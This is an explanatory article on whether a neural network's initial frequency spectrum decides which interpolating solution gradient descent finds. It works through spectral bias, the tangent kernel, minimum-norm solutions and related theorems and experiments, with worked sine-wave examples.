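# Does a neural network's initial frequency spectrum determine the solution gradient descent finds?

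## What is a network's initial spectrum, and why might it decide the trained solution?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them multipliers called weights. Training starts from random parameter values and changes them step by step to bring the function's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how the total error on the examples (the loss) would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a few examples at a time.

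Large networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, often far more. In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with about 1.5 million parameters on 400 examples of Boston house prices. A network like that can match every training example exactly, in infinitely many ways. Networks can even fit random pairings of inputs and outputs with 100% accuracy, as Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. A trained function that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating solution. Some interpolating solutions are better than others because they have lower test error, which is the error on new examples from the same source.

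The slow sine wave sin(πx) takes two units of x to complete a cycle. Sampling it at x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on gives the values 1, −1, 1, −1. The slow wave fits these points exactly, but so does sin(πx) + sin(10πx), which adds a ripple ten times as fast, because the ripple is zero at every sampled point. Between those points, the second curve fits badly. Its mean squared error against the slow wave is one half, the same as a flat line at zero. Even if the ripple were a hundred times taller, the training error would still be zero.

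Suppose a network already computes something like the ripple before training begins. The ripple causes no error at the dots, so it isn't obvious why training would remove it. Fitting the slow wave might still remove it as a side effect, because changing the weights changes the output everywhere. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) report an experiment on this pair of waves and argue that the ripple stays.

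### The spectrum of a function

Most functions that come up in practice are sums of waves, slow ones and fast ones, and the Fourier transform gives the amount of each. For a network's function $f$ it is

$$\hat f(k)=\int f(x)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k\cdot x}\,dx .$$

For a network with $d$ inputs, $k$ is a list of $d$ frequencies, one per input. The size of $\hat f(k)$ is the strength of the wave that makes $k$ cycles per unit of $x$. In the picture above, the slow wave is at $k=0.5$ and the ripple is at $k=5$. Rahaman and colleagues describe low-frequency functions as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations".

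Low-frequency functions are smooth. In one dimension, the second derivative of $f$, which measures how sharply the curve bends, can't exceed $4\pi^2\int k^2|\hat f(k)|\,dk$ in magnitude, so a curve without high frequencies can't bend sharply anywhere. Ramasinghe and colleagues rely on this when they judge regression experiments (where the output is a number, not a category) by how smoothly the trained network runs between its training points. That measure is reasonable only if the true function is smooth.

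The integral runs over all of space, but a network's output usually doesn't shrink to zero far from the data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The function such a network computes typically continues in a straight line forever, so the integral diverges. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore set the function to zero outside a bounded region that contains all the data. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this region can be the box of all such images. This loses little, because a classifier's output for pixel values far outside that range doesn't matter. But if the function isn't already close to zero at the edge of the region, cutting it off creates a jump, which adds high frequencies that have nothing to do with the network. Fading the function out gradually at the edge avoids most of this.

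The initial function is the input-output function that a network computes before training, and its Fourier transform is the initial spectrum. The spectrum depends on the network's design and the size of its random weights. For example, a single unit that outputs tanh(wx + b) produces a smooth step from −1 up to 1 (for positive w). A larger w makes the step steeper, which requires stronger high frequencies. Xu (2018), in *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis*, derives the transform. Its strength at high frequencies is governed by the factor $\exp(-\pi^2|k|/|w|)$, where k is the frequency in cycles per unit of x. At one cycle per unit of x, this factor is about 0.00005 for w = 1 and 0.37 for w = 10.

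Increasing the initialisation scale, the overall size of the random initial weights, is therefore an easy way to give a network of such units a high-frequency start. This means that the initial function has substantial energy above the frequencies needed to fit the data. The type of unit also matters. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the initial spectrum stayed concentrated at low frequencies as they added layers of ReLU units, whereas each added layer of sine or Gaussian units increased the energy at high frequencies.

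Computing the whole spectrum is impractical for a network with hundreds of inputs, because the number of possible frequency lists grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, used two substitutes. They took the Fourier transform along the direction in input space in which the training images vary most. They also averaged the output over neighbouring training images, then treated the average as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. The "spectrum" of an image classifier generally means a substitute of this sort.

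### The function's frequency and the image's frequency

An image's frequencies describe how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A plain grey square has only frequency zero, while a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. The function that the network computes has its own, separate frequencies, which describe how the network's output changes as the image itself changes.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the classifier is a function of 784 numbers. If this function has a lot of energy at high frequencies, a small change in one pixel's brightness can change the output a lot. This happens with adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

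The claim about initial spectra concerns the frequencies of the function a network computes, not the frequencies in its input images. A photograph of gravel is full of high image frequencies, but a classifier that outputs "gravel" for that photograph and for every slightly altered copy of it has a low-frequency function in that neighbourhood. The two kinds of frequency are somewhat related. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found that the way image classifiers favour low function frequencies is sensitive to the low image frequencies common in natural pictures.

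### What else could pick the solution

Gradient descent finds one of infinitely many interpolating solutions, and on real data it is usually a decent one, even without an added penalty for complexity. This preference for some interpolating solutions over others is called implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure or the architecture rather than an explicit penalty. One possible source is spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, which is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit low frequencies before high ones. For example, a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) first produces something close to sin(x) and adds the sin(2x) component later.

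To follow how training moves the whole function, and not just its values at the training points, theorists use the tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′ it is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs, where θ stands for all the parameters. If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. If it is zero, the step leaves x alone, at least to first order.

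In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, each parameter moves so little during training that the tangent kernel barely changes. In this kernel regime, the network behaves like its initial function plus a correction proportional to the parameter changes, and theorists can solve this linear model exactly. In feature learning, the tangent kernel changes substantially as the network's internal quantities adapt to the data, so the linear model no longer applies. Results from the kernel regime may or may not carry over to feature learning.

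One established account of implicit regularisation is that gradient descent finds a minimum-norm solution, the interpolating solution with the smallest value of some norm (a measure of size), taken from either zero or the starting point. The choice matters because the two can give different solutions, as in a model with two parameters, a and b, whose only training example requires that a + b = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b stays fixed. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the smallest solution. Training from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5), which is the solution nearest the start but not the smallest. The difference a − b corresponds to the ripple, because the data don't constrain it and training leaves it unchanged.

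The other established account concerns classification. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, common classification losses keep falling as its outputs grow, so the weights can keep growing without settling. In the settings theorists can analyse, the classifier then drifts toward a maximum-margin solution, which keeps the training points as far as possible from the decision boundary for a fixed parameter norm. That definition does not involve the initial weights, which is a difficulty for the view that initialization determines the solution.

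### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the initial spectrum determines which interpolating solution gradient descent finds. If so, ordinary networks do well on test data because their standard random starts happen to be low-frequency, and the same networks would do badly from a high-frequency start. Ramasinghe and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that the good generalisation of ReLU networks is "merely a consequence of them having biased initial spectra".

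In the weak form, the initial spectrum is one of several influences, along with the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and the data. Ramasinghe and colleagues also give this version in the introduction to the same preprint, where they suggest only that a low-frequency initial spectrum can partly explain why modern architectures generalise.

Even the strong form needs a qualification, because the initial function doesn't determine the tangent kernel. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of duplicating parts of a network so that its initial output is exactly zero for every input. One leaves the kernel unchanged, while the other doubles the contribution of the last two layers and removes the rest. Both networks start with the same function, and so the same empty spectrum, but they train differently. The strong form is therefore defensible only if it says that the initial spectrum picks the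 solution when the architecture, kernel and data are held fixed.

The weak form is easier to believe. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* describes a set-up in which changing the initialisation scale moves networks trained by SGD from good test performance to memorising the training set while learning almost nothing that generalises. The size of this effect depends on the loss and the type of unit, and it is most extreme with sine units. The result is only indirect evidence about spectra, because larger weights change the tangent kernel as well as the initial function.

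### Where the claim comes from

The idea predates the papers that state it most strongly. In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a network on 600 points from a staircase-shaped function, once from small random weights (standard deviation 0.1) and once from large ones (standard deviation 10). The initial function was flat with the small weights and fluctuated wildly with the large weights. Both networks fitted the training points, but on 1,200 test points the network that started with small weights did well, while the other network's output fluctuated badly.

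They reason that a finite set of samples can determine frequencies only up to a limit, which is half a cycle per gap between samples when the points are evenly spaced. Above that limit, they suggest, the trained network "tends to inherit these high-frequency components from the initial output". They offered this as an intuition, without proof. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect either. With large weights, they also had trouble seeing the usual order of learning, from low frequencies to high, so more had changed than the starting function. Xu argued similarly in August 2018 that all well-fitted networks agree within the range the samples determine, and that above it gradient descent doesn't push the frequencies in any particular direction.

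Zhang and colleagues, including Xu, then tried to justify the postulate. They proved that in the kernel regime, a network trained on a regression problem ends at the interpolating solution closest to its initial function, as measured by a norm that the tangent kernel defines. Part of the initial function therefore survives training, though that part shrinks as the number of training examples grows. This proof is the strongest support for the idea, but it doesn't cover cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which reaches its minimum only when the weights are infinite. It also doesn't show that the surviving part is mostly high-frequency. The support for that claim comes from spectral bias and experiments.

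In 2022, Ramasinghe and colleagues extended the idea beyond the kernel regime. They proved a very general form of spectral bias, with no assumption about width, and tested high-frequency initialisations on nine well-known image classifiers. They also asked the field to shift its attention from architecture and gradient descent to initialisation. The version published at ICML a year later, *How much does Initialization Affect Generalization?* (Ramasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023), is more cautious. The title is now a question, the theorem is now a "weak" spectral bias law about sufficiently high frequencies, and they acknowledge in the introduction that the optimisation procedure also provides an important bias. They kept the line about ReLU networks and "merely a consequence".

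## Why would gradient descent leave initial high frequencies in place?

The claim about initial spectra concerns the function a network computes, but gradient descent updates the network's parameters. The chain rule relates changes in the parameters to changes in the function. The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training runs in continuous time $t$.

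Suppose there are $n$ training examples, with inputs $x_i$ and right answers $y_i$. Let $\ell'_i$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output there. For squared error it is proportional to the output minus the right answer, so it is zero once the network fits that example. Under gradient flow the parameters move at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i(t)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i).$$

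Moving the parameters changes the output at every input $x$, at a rate of $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\,\ell'_i(t),$$

where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Each training point moves the output at $x$ in proportion to the kernel between the two points and to the error still left at the training point. Adding up these changes from the start of training to time $T$ gives

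$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,\ell'_i(t)\,dt .$$

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) credits this formula to Domingos, who introduced it in 2020. The initial function $f_0$ appears unchanged as a separate term, and training adds a sum of kernel terms to it, one centred on each training point.

Real training uses finite steps and random batches. Guo and colleagues proved that the expected output keeps the same kernel structure under SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSprop and Adam, up to an error proportional to the step size. Only the weighting of the terms changes with the optimiser. Their proof assumes smooth units, so the stochastic version of the result doesn't cover ReLU networks.

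If the kernel terms in the formula added up to the target minus the initial function $f_0$, nothing of $f_0$ would be left. Whether an initial ripple survives therefore depends on whether the kernel terms contain frequencies high enough to cancel it.

### Why fast waves train slowly

The answer is clearest when the kernel stays fixed. Take half the squared error as the loss, so that $\ell'_i$ is exactly the error $e=f-y$, and suppose the training points are so dense that the sum becomes an integral:

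$$\frac{d e_t(x)}{dt}=-\int K(x,x')\,e_t(x')\,dx' .$$

This integral multiplies some error patterns by a constant without changing their shape. These patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each one's constant is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the error contains an amount $\alpha$ of such a pattern, then $d\alpha/dt=-\lambda\alpha$, so $\alpha(t)=\alpha(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$. A pattern with $\lambda=1$ shrinks to 1% of its initial size in 4.6 units of time, while one with $\lambda=0.01$ takes 460 units.

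The same holds when gradient descent takes finite steps. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) analyses models that are weighted sums of fixed functions, where training changes only the weights. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies an error component by $1-\eta\lambda$. Training never changes any part of the error that the fixed functions can't represent.

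To see which patterns have small eigenvalues, suppose the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, $K(x,x')=\kappa(x-x')$, and the inputs spread evenly over a line. Then

$$\int \kappa(x-x')\,e^{2\pi i k x'}\,dx'=\hat\kappa(k)\,e^{2\pi i k x},$$

so the eigenfunctions are waves, and the eigenvalue of the wave with frequency $k$ is the kernel's own Fourier transform at $k$. A smooth kernel has little energy at high frequencies, which means small eigenvalues there. Intuitively, a smooth kernel spreads each correction over a neighbourhood. A slow error has the same sign throughout the neighbourhood, so the corrections add up, but a fast error keeps changing sign and they mostly cancel. If $\hat\kappa(k)$ falls as $1/k^2$, a wave ten times as fast takes a hundred times as long to fit.

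How much more slowly a network learns high frequencies than low ones depends on how smooth its units' response is. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact frequency equation for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, in the kernel regime. High frequencies evolve polynomially slower than low ones for some units and exponentially slower for smoother units. ReLU has a kink, so its slowdown is polynomial, the weaker of the two. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) also attributes ReLU's weaker spectral bias to its kinks, which allow the network to represent non-smooth functions.

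Real inputs aren't spread evenly over a line. According to a history in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), two groups proved spectral bias in 2019 for very wide two-layer networks with uniformly distributed inputs, and later papers extended the result to non-uniform inputs. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the kernel account as an explanation "for certain situations", which seems right. In general, waves are not eigenfunctions of the kernel. Wang and Gu show that the change at one frequency then depends on the error at that frequency, which is damped, and on the errors at all the others. A low-frequency error can therefore produce high-frequency changes in the network's output. They prove which frequency is learned first only for pairs that meet certain conditions, and state that lower frequencies don't always converge faster.

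### Slow fitting is different from survival

Once training reaches an interpolating solution, the initial high frequencies no longer cause any error at the training points, even if gradient descent removed that error slowly. If this slowness were the only reason initial high frequencies survived, they would survive only in networks whose training stopped early.

Initial high frequencies can also survive complete training, for a related reason. In the earlier example, the samples of sin(πx) at x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on alternate between 1 and −1. Suppose the initial function is 0.5 sin(9πx), which makes 4.5 cycles per unit of x. At the samples, it alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. Each value is half the correct one, so training has an error to correct.

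With a fixed kernel whose transform falls as $1/k^2$, the correction turns out to be a zigzag of straight lines through the missing values. Fourier analysis of that zigzag gives 0.405 of the slow wave sin(πx), but only 0.005 of sin(9πx). The final function fits every sample exactly, and its ripple has gone from 0.5 to 0.505. The ripple did cause training error, and gradient descent cancelled that error with a slow wave. Training for longer wouldn't remove the ripple, because no error remains. (The earlier ripple, sin(10πx), gets no correction in the first place.)

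This is the best argument for the claim about initial spectra, but it assumes a smooth, fixed kernel, so we need a more general argument to cover feature learning.

### A theorem for any architecture

Ramasinghe and colleagues give a more general result in their Theorem 5.1. It assumes that the network's output is continuous in the input and differentiable almost everywhere, and that its parameter gradient is bounded over any bounded region of inputs. All standard networks meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes training by gradient flow, but allows any differentiable loss function.

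Let $g_t$ be the network's function at time $t$, set to zero outside a bounded region that contains the data. The first part of the theorem is an equation for its spectrum:

$$\frac{d\hat g_t(k)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i(t)\int K_t(x,x_i)\,e^{-2\pi i k\cdot x}\,dx .$$

Second, this rate of change approaches zero at high frequencies. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a threshold frequency $k_0$ above which the rate is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

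The proof starts from the evolution equation for $f_t(x)$, which holds for a network of any width. Theorists usually assume infinite width to keep the kernel constant or to prove that training succeeds, but this theorem requires neither a constant kernel nor successful training. Taking the Fourier transform of both sides, and moving the time derivative outside the integral, gives the equation for the spectrum. The kernel $K_t(x,x_i)$, as a function of $x$, is bounded inside the region and zero outside, so its absolute value has a finite integral. By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, the Fourier transform of any such function tends to zero as $k$ grows. The right side of the spectrum's equation is a sum of $n$ of these transforms, each multiplied by a finite number, so it also tends to zero.

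Intuitively, the lemma holds because a very fast wave completes its cycle before the function it multiplies has changed much, so the positive and negative halves of the cycle nearly cancel. For example, if the function equals 1 between 0 and 1 and is zero elsewhere, its transform at frequency $k$ is at most $1/(\pi k)$ in size. The 2023 paper gives the same argument for ordinary gradient descent with small steps, to first order in the step size.

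Earlier theorems were less general than Theorem 5.1. In *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved results, including explicit decay rates, for the initial, intermediate and final stages of training, with many layers and a large class of loss functions. But Ramasinghe and colleagues point out that those proofs apply only to chain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, while many modern image classifiers have connections that skip layers. Wang and Gu list further conditions, including parameters that stay bounded throughout training. Theorem 5.1, which the 2022 preprint introduced as "the first completely general proof of the spectral bias", covers skip connections, sine units, cross-entropy and feature learning all at once.

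### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is so general because it asserts so little. Consider a model with two trainable parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(x)=0.1\,a\sin(2\pi x)+10\,b\sin(200\pi x).$$

Each wave trains at a speed proportional to the square of the number in front of it, so the wave with frequency 100 trains 10,000 times as fast as the wave with frequency 1. This is the opposite of spectral bias, yet Theorem 5.1 holds for the model because very little changes far above frequency 100. The theorem doesn't specify the threshold, the rate of decline or the order of learning below the threshold. Ramasinghe and colleagues concede in the 2023 version that the threshold depends on the architecture, and they rely on experiments to argue that practical networks can reach the relevant frequencies.

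A second gap is that the theorem describes a single moment in training. The threshold can move as training goes on, and small changes can accumulate: a rate of 0.001 kept up for 10,000 units of time adds up to 10. The total change over training also vanishes at high frequencies, but this doesn't close the gap, because it is true of any two bounded functions on a bounded region. By the same lemma, both of their spectra vanish at high frequencies, so the difference between them does too. This would hold even if the final function came from an unrelated network trained on other data.

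The most serious gap is that the theorem bounds only the absolute size of the change that training makes at high frequencies. The initial ripple survives only if that change is small relative to the ripple. Because the initial spectrum itself vanishes at high frequencies, even a tiny change there can be relatively large.

Rahaman and colleagues show that the spectrum of a ReLU network, which is a piecewise linear function, falls with frequency $k$ as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In directions perpendicular to the boundaries between pieces, it can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$. Where the spectrum falls at least as fast as $k^{-(\Delta+1)}$, their upper bound on its rate of change during training falls only as $k^{-\Delta}$. Relative to the spectrum, the bound therefore grows in proportion to frequency. The true change may be much smaller, but the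 bound doesn't rule out gradient descent completely rewriting the high end of the spectrum.

Wang and Gu prove that in their models of fixed functions, under suitable decay conditions, the model's strength at a high frequency becomes negligible compared with the target's and stays so throughout training. However, their theorem requires the model to start at zero, so there are no initial high frequencies to preserve.

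So for networks whose kernel changes, no theorem here shows that an initial high-frequency component stays put.

### Measurements of the order of learning

The evidence that networks usually fit low frequencies first is much stronger than the general theory. Xu and colleagues reported it in July 2018 for several architectures, unit types and training algorithms, on real and synthetic data. Rahaman and colleagues had found it independently a month earlier. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest.

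They also trained on two classes of MNIST digits, adding a wave to the correct labels as noise and measuring the error against clean labels on held-out images. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's best score, but high-frequency noise hardly affected it. With high-frequency noise, the best score came early in training, before the network had fitted the noise, and the score got worse once it had. So high frequencies are slow to change, but ordinary training on a real data set can change them when fitting the labels requires it.

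In Experiment 2, Ramasinghe and colleagues extended the test to other units. They trained networks with four layers of 256 ReLU, Gaussian or sine units, where a Gaussian unit responds with a bell-shaped bump. The training data were dense samples of a sum of six sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 30. All three networks fitted the low frequencies first. Convergence slowed as frequency rose, and how sharply it slowed depended on the type of unit and the scheme for drawing the initial weights. This supports the view that spectral bias occurs in practice at modest frequencies, where Theorem 5.1 gives no guarantee.

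But these experiments measure how slowly a network adds a high frequency that the target contains and the network lacks. The claim about initial spectra requires that a network is also slow to remove a high frequency it already has. The two are equivalent with a fixed kernel, because only the difference between the network's output and the target matters, but they may not be equivalent in a real network.

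Two of the standard explanations for why gradient descent adds high frequencies slowly weaken when the network already has them. Xu and colleagues proved that for tanh networks with small weights, the gradient from a low-frequency error exponentially outweighs the gradient from a high-frequency one, as long as neither frequency has converged. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose initial high frequencies come from large weights. Rahaman and colleagues reason that a ReLU network needs large weights to express high frequencies and that gradient descent can only increase the weights gradually. This delay doesn't apply to a network that starts with large weights.

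Another of their experiments counts more directly against the idea that high frequencies persist by default. After training a network on waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, they shifted all its parameters in random directions. The high frequencies deteriorated much sooner than the low ones, which suggests that high-frequency components depend on many finely tuned parameters. If so, training that moves the parameters a long way could destroy the initial high frequencies by accident. Gradient descent doesn't move the parameters in random directions, though, so this is only weak evidence.

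### When the usual order fails

Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, directly tested the removal of initial high frequencies. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and took points on a sphere as input. In the first set of runs, the target was zero everywhere, so training only had to erase the initial function at 100 sample points. Zhai split the error into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere.

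With the hidden weights fixed and an ordinary start, low frequencies converged first, and the training loss fell to 0.0000062 within 10,000 passes through the data. Zhai then started the network from a rapidly varying pattern, sin(10τ)cos(10φ), where τ and φ are the two angles that locate a point on the sphere. From this start, higher frequencies converged first, and the loss fell only to 0.00068, about 110 times as high. When Zhai also trained the hidden weights, the order again reversed, and the best loss was 57 times that of the ordinary start.

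The higher losses fit the view that initial high frequencies are hard to erase. The reversed order is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears, because Zhai's charts for these runs show only components that are constant around the sphere's axis or complete one cycle around it. The starting pattern completes ten cycles, so the charts don't show it.

Zhai also defines the order of learning by how fast each error falls in absolute terms. Under that definition, a high-frequency error of size 100 with eigenvalue 0.02 counts as learned faster than a low-frequency error of size 1 with eigenvalue 1, because it initially falls by 2 per unit of time instead of 1, even though it takes 50 times as long to halve. Zhai similarly attributes the order to the size of the errors as well as their frequency. A high-frequency start can therefore reverse the order without making high frequencies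 easier to remove.

On a second target, a mixture of slower and faster waves, the high-frequency start again reversed the order, but it made the target easier to fit, not harder as with the flat target. The training loss was 0.00091, against 0.0057 for the ordinary start, with fixed hidden weights, and 0.00084 against 0.0032 with trained ones. Zhai shows one run per case, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

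The tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones can also weaken in a network that starts without high frequencies. Ramasinghe and colleagues gave two Gaussian networks low-frequency initial functions, one by drawing small random weights and the other by first training the network to output a constant. They then trained both on a few samples from a sum of two slow waves. The network with small random weights learned a smooth function, while the pre-trained one learned a jagged function. In a separate test on six sine waves, the difference in learning speed between low and high frequencies was much smaller for the network pre-trained on a constant. They infer that this network started changing high frequencies before the low ones had converged. Two networks that both start without high frequencies can therefore reach very different solutions, because their weights give them different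 learning speeds at each frequency.

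## How does the initial function enter the minimum-norm solution of a very wide network?

When a very wide network learns a regression problem, the formula for the trained function includes the initial function as a term. The formula comes from ordinary linear regression with more parameters than examples.

### Linear regression with spare parameters

Suppose a model computes $f(x)=\phi(x)\cdot\theta$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of fixed features of the input and $\theta$ is a vector of adjustable weights. The rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the feature vectors of the $n$ training inputs, and the vector $y$ contains the target outputs. The model fits every training example when $\Phi\theta=y$. If there are more weights than examples and no row of $\Phi$ is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many $\theta$ satisfy this equation.

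The gradient of half the squared error is $\Phi^\top(\Phi\theta-y)$, which is always a weighted sum of the rows of $\Phi$. Gradient descent can therefore move $\theta$ only along those rows. Any part of $\theta$ perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value forever. Training from $\theta_0$ ends at

$$\theta_\infty=\theta_0+\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}(y-\Phi\theta_0).$$

$\theta_\infty$ is the interpolating solution closest to $\theta_0$. Any other interpolating solution differs from it by a vector $v$ with $\Phi v=0$. Training moves the parameters only along combinations of the rows of $\Phi$, so $v$ is perpendicular to $\theta_\infty-\theta_0$. By Pythagoras, the other solution's squared distance from $\theta_0$ is $|\theta_\infty-\theta_0|^2+|v|^2$. In the earlier two-parameter example, $a-b$ stayed fixed because training doesn't move the parameters in directions perpendicular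 to the rows.

If training starts at zero, the solution nearest the starting point is also the smallest, which is why people often say that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution. From any other start, it finds the smallest solution plus the part of $\theta_0$ perpendicular to the rows.

### The same formula for a network

In the kernel regime, a network with parameters $\theta$ computes approximately $f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$. This is linear regression again. The features are the gradients at the start, the parameters are the changes from $\theta_0$, and the values to fit are $y-f_0(X)$, the errors of the initial function at the training inputs $X$. The changes start at zero, so gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that corrects those errors. In the regression formula, the products of features become values of the tangent kernel $K$:

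$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,(y-f_0(X)).$$

Here $K(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K(X,X)$ is the table of these values for all pairs of training inputs. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, credit the result to a 2019 paper by Lee and co-authors. They prove that the gap between the real network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

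They also interpret the formula in Bayesian terms. The initial function is a prior guess, the kernel describes which departures from that guess are likely, and the trained function is the best estimate given noise-free observations. In this interpretation, an ordinary network starts from a random guess unrelated to the problem.

Zhang and colleagues translate distance between weights into distance between functions. The smallest parameter change that alters the function by $g$ has squared length

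$$\|g\|_K^2=\sum_i\frac{\langle g,\varphi_i\rangle^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\varphi_i$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues, and $\langle g,\varphi_i\rangle$ the amount of each pattern in $g$. A change in a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 costs a hundred times as much as an equal change in a pattern with eigenvalue 1. The trained function is the interpolating solution with the smallest $\|f-f_0\|_K$.

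The loss function drops out of this result. Any loss that reaches its minimum only at an exact fit leads to the same solution, though by a different route. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four samples of sin(4x), once with squared errors and once with fourth powers. The two trained curves overlapped at all 500 test points. (Cross-entropy remains the exception.)

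### What remains of the initial function

Let $\mathcal I[v]$ stand for $K(\cdot,X)K(X,X)^{-1}v$, the function that training from zero would reach if the labels were $v$. Doubling the labels doubles this function, and adding two sets of labels adds the two functions. The formula therefore splits into

$$f_\infty=\mathcal I[y]+f_0-\mathcal I[f_0(X)].$$

By Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues, the trained function is the solution reached from a zero initial function, plus the actual initial function, minus the kernel's reconstruction of that initial function from its values at the training inputs. The last two terms form a remainder, $f_0-\mathcal I[f_0(X)]$, which is zero at every training input and so causes no training error.

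The labels $y$ don't appear in the remainder, so in the kernel regime a given initialization adds the same term to the solution whether the labels are clean, noisy or from a different task.

Starting at $f_0$ and fitting a target $f$ is also equivalent to starting at zero, fitting $f-f_0$, and then adding $f_0$ back. A fast ripple in $f_0$ therefore becomes part of the target the network has to fit, with its sign reversed. If the network could learn that ripple from the available samples, adding $f_0$ back would cancel it.

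Theorem 3 turns this into a statement about test error. Suppose the labels are exact values of $f$, and the random initial functions average to zero at every input. Then the expected squared error, taken over random starts with the kernel held fixed, is

$$\mathbb E\,\|f_\infty-f\|^2=\|\mathcal I[f(X)]-f\|^2+\mathbb E\,\|f_0-\mathcal I[f_0(X)]\|^2 .$$

The error $f_\infty-f$ is the zero-start error plus the remainder. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross-term, which averages to zero because it is linear in $f_0$.

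The assumption that $f_0$ averages to zero over random initializations is mild. Reversing the sign of every output-layer parameter turns $f_0$ into $-f_0$ and leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, and standard random initializations make the two versions equally likely.

The added term can't be negative, so on average a random start gives an error at least as large as a zero start with the same kernel. A particular start can do better. If $f_0$ equaled the target, the trained function would equal it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that a start learned from related problems could lower the error for this reason.

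Frequency does not appear in the theorem. It matters only because a smooth kernel reconstructs low-frequency functions from a few samples much better than high-frequency ones, so the remainder consists mostly of high frequencies.

### A wave that the samples miss

Suppose the target is again sin(πx), sampled at the positive and negative half-integers, and the initial function is 0.5 sin(10πx). The initial function is zero at every sample, so any kernel's reconstruction of it is zero everywhere, and it remains unchanged in the trained network's function.

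The initial sine wave has a mean square of 0.125, half its squared amplitude. If the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, the wave adds exactly this amount to the mean squared error of the solution started from zero. That solution's error reverses sign from one unit of x to the next while the wave repeats, so the product of the two averages to zero. If the kernel's Fourier transform falls as $1/k^2$, the solution started from zero joins the samples with straight lines and has a mean squared error of 0.023. Starting from the wave raises this to 0.148.

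Moving the samples doesn't help if they stay one unit apart. The wave completes five full cycles between neighbouring samples, so it equals 0.5 sin(10πs) at s, s + 1, s + 2 and so on, just as a constant function with that value would.

With samples at 0.45, 1.45 and so on, that constant is 0.5. Training with the straight-line kernel then lowers the whole function by 0.5, which removes the error at the samples but leaves the ripple, now centred on −0.5. The remainder has a mean square of 0.375, three times that of the original wave. Training reduces the distance to the target in the kernel norm, but it can still increase the mean squared error.

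Denser samples do expose the wave, once there are more than two per cycle. For the straight-line kernel, the added error is:

| Samples per unit of x | Initial wave at the samples | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at half-integers | always 0 | 0.125 |
| 1, moved left by 0.05 | always 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10, at multiples of 0.1 | always 0 | 0.125 |
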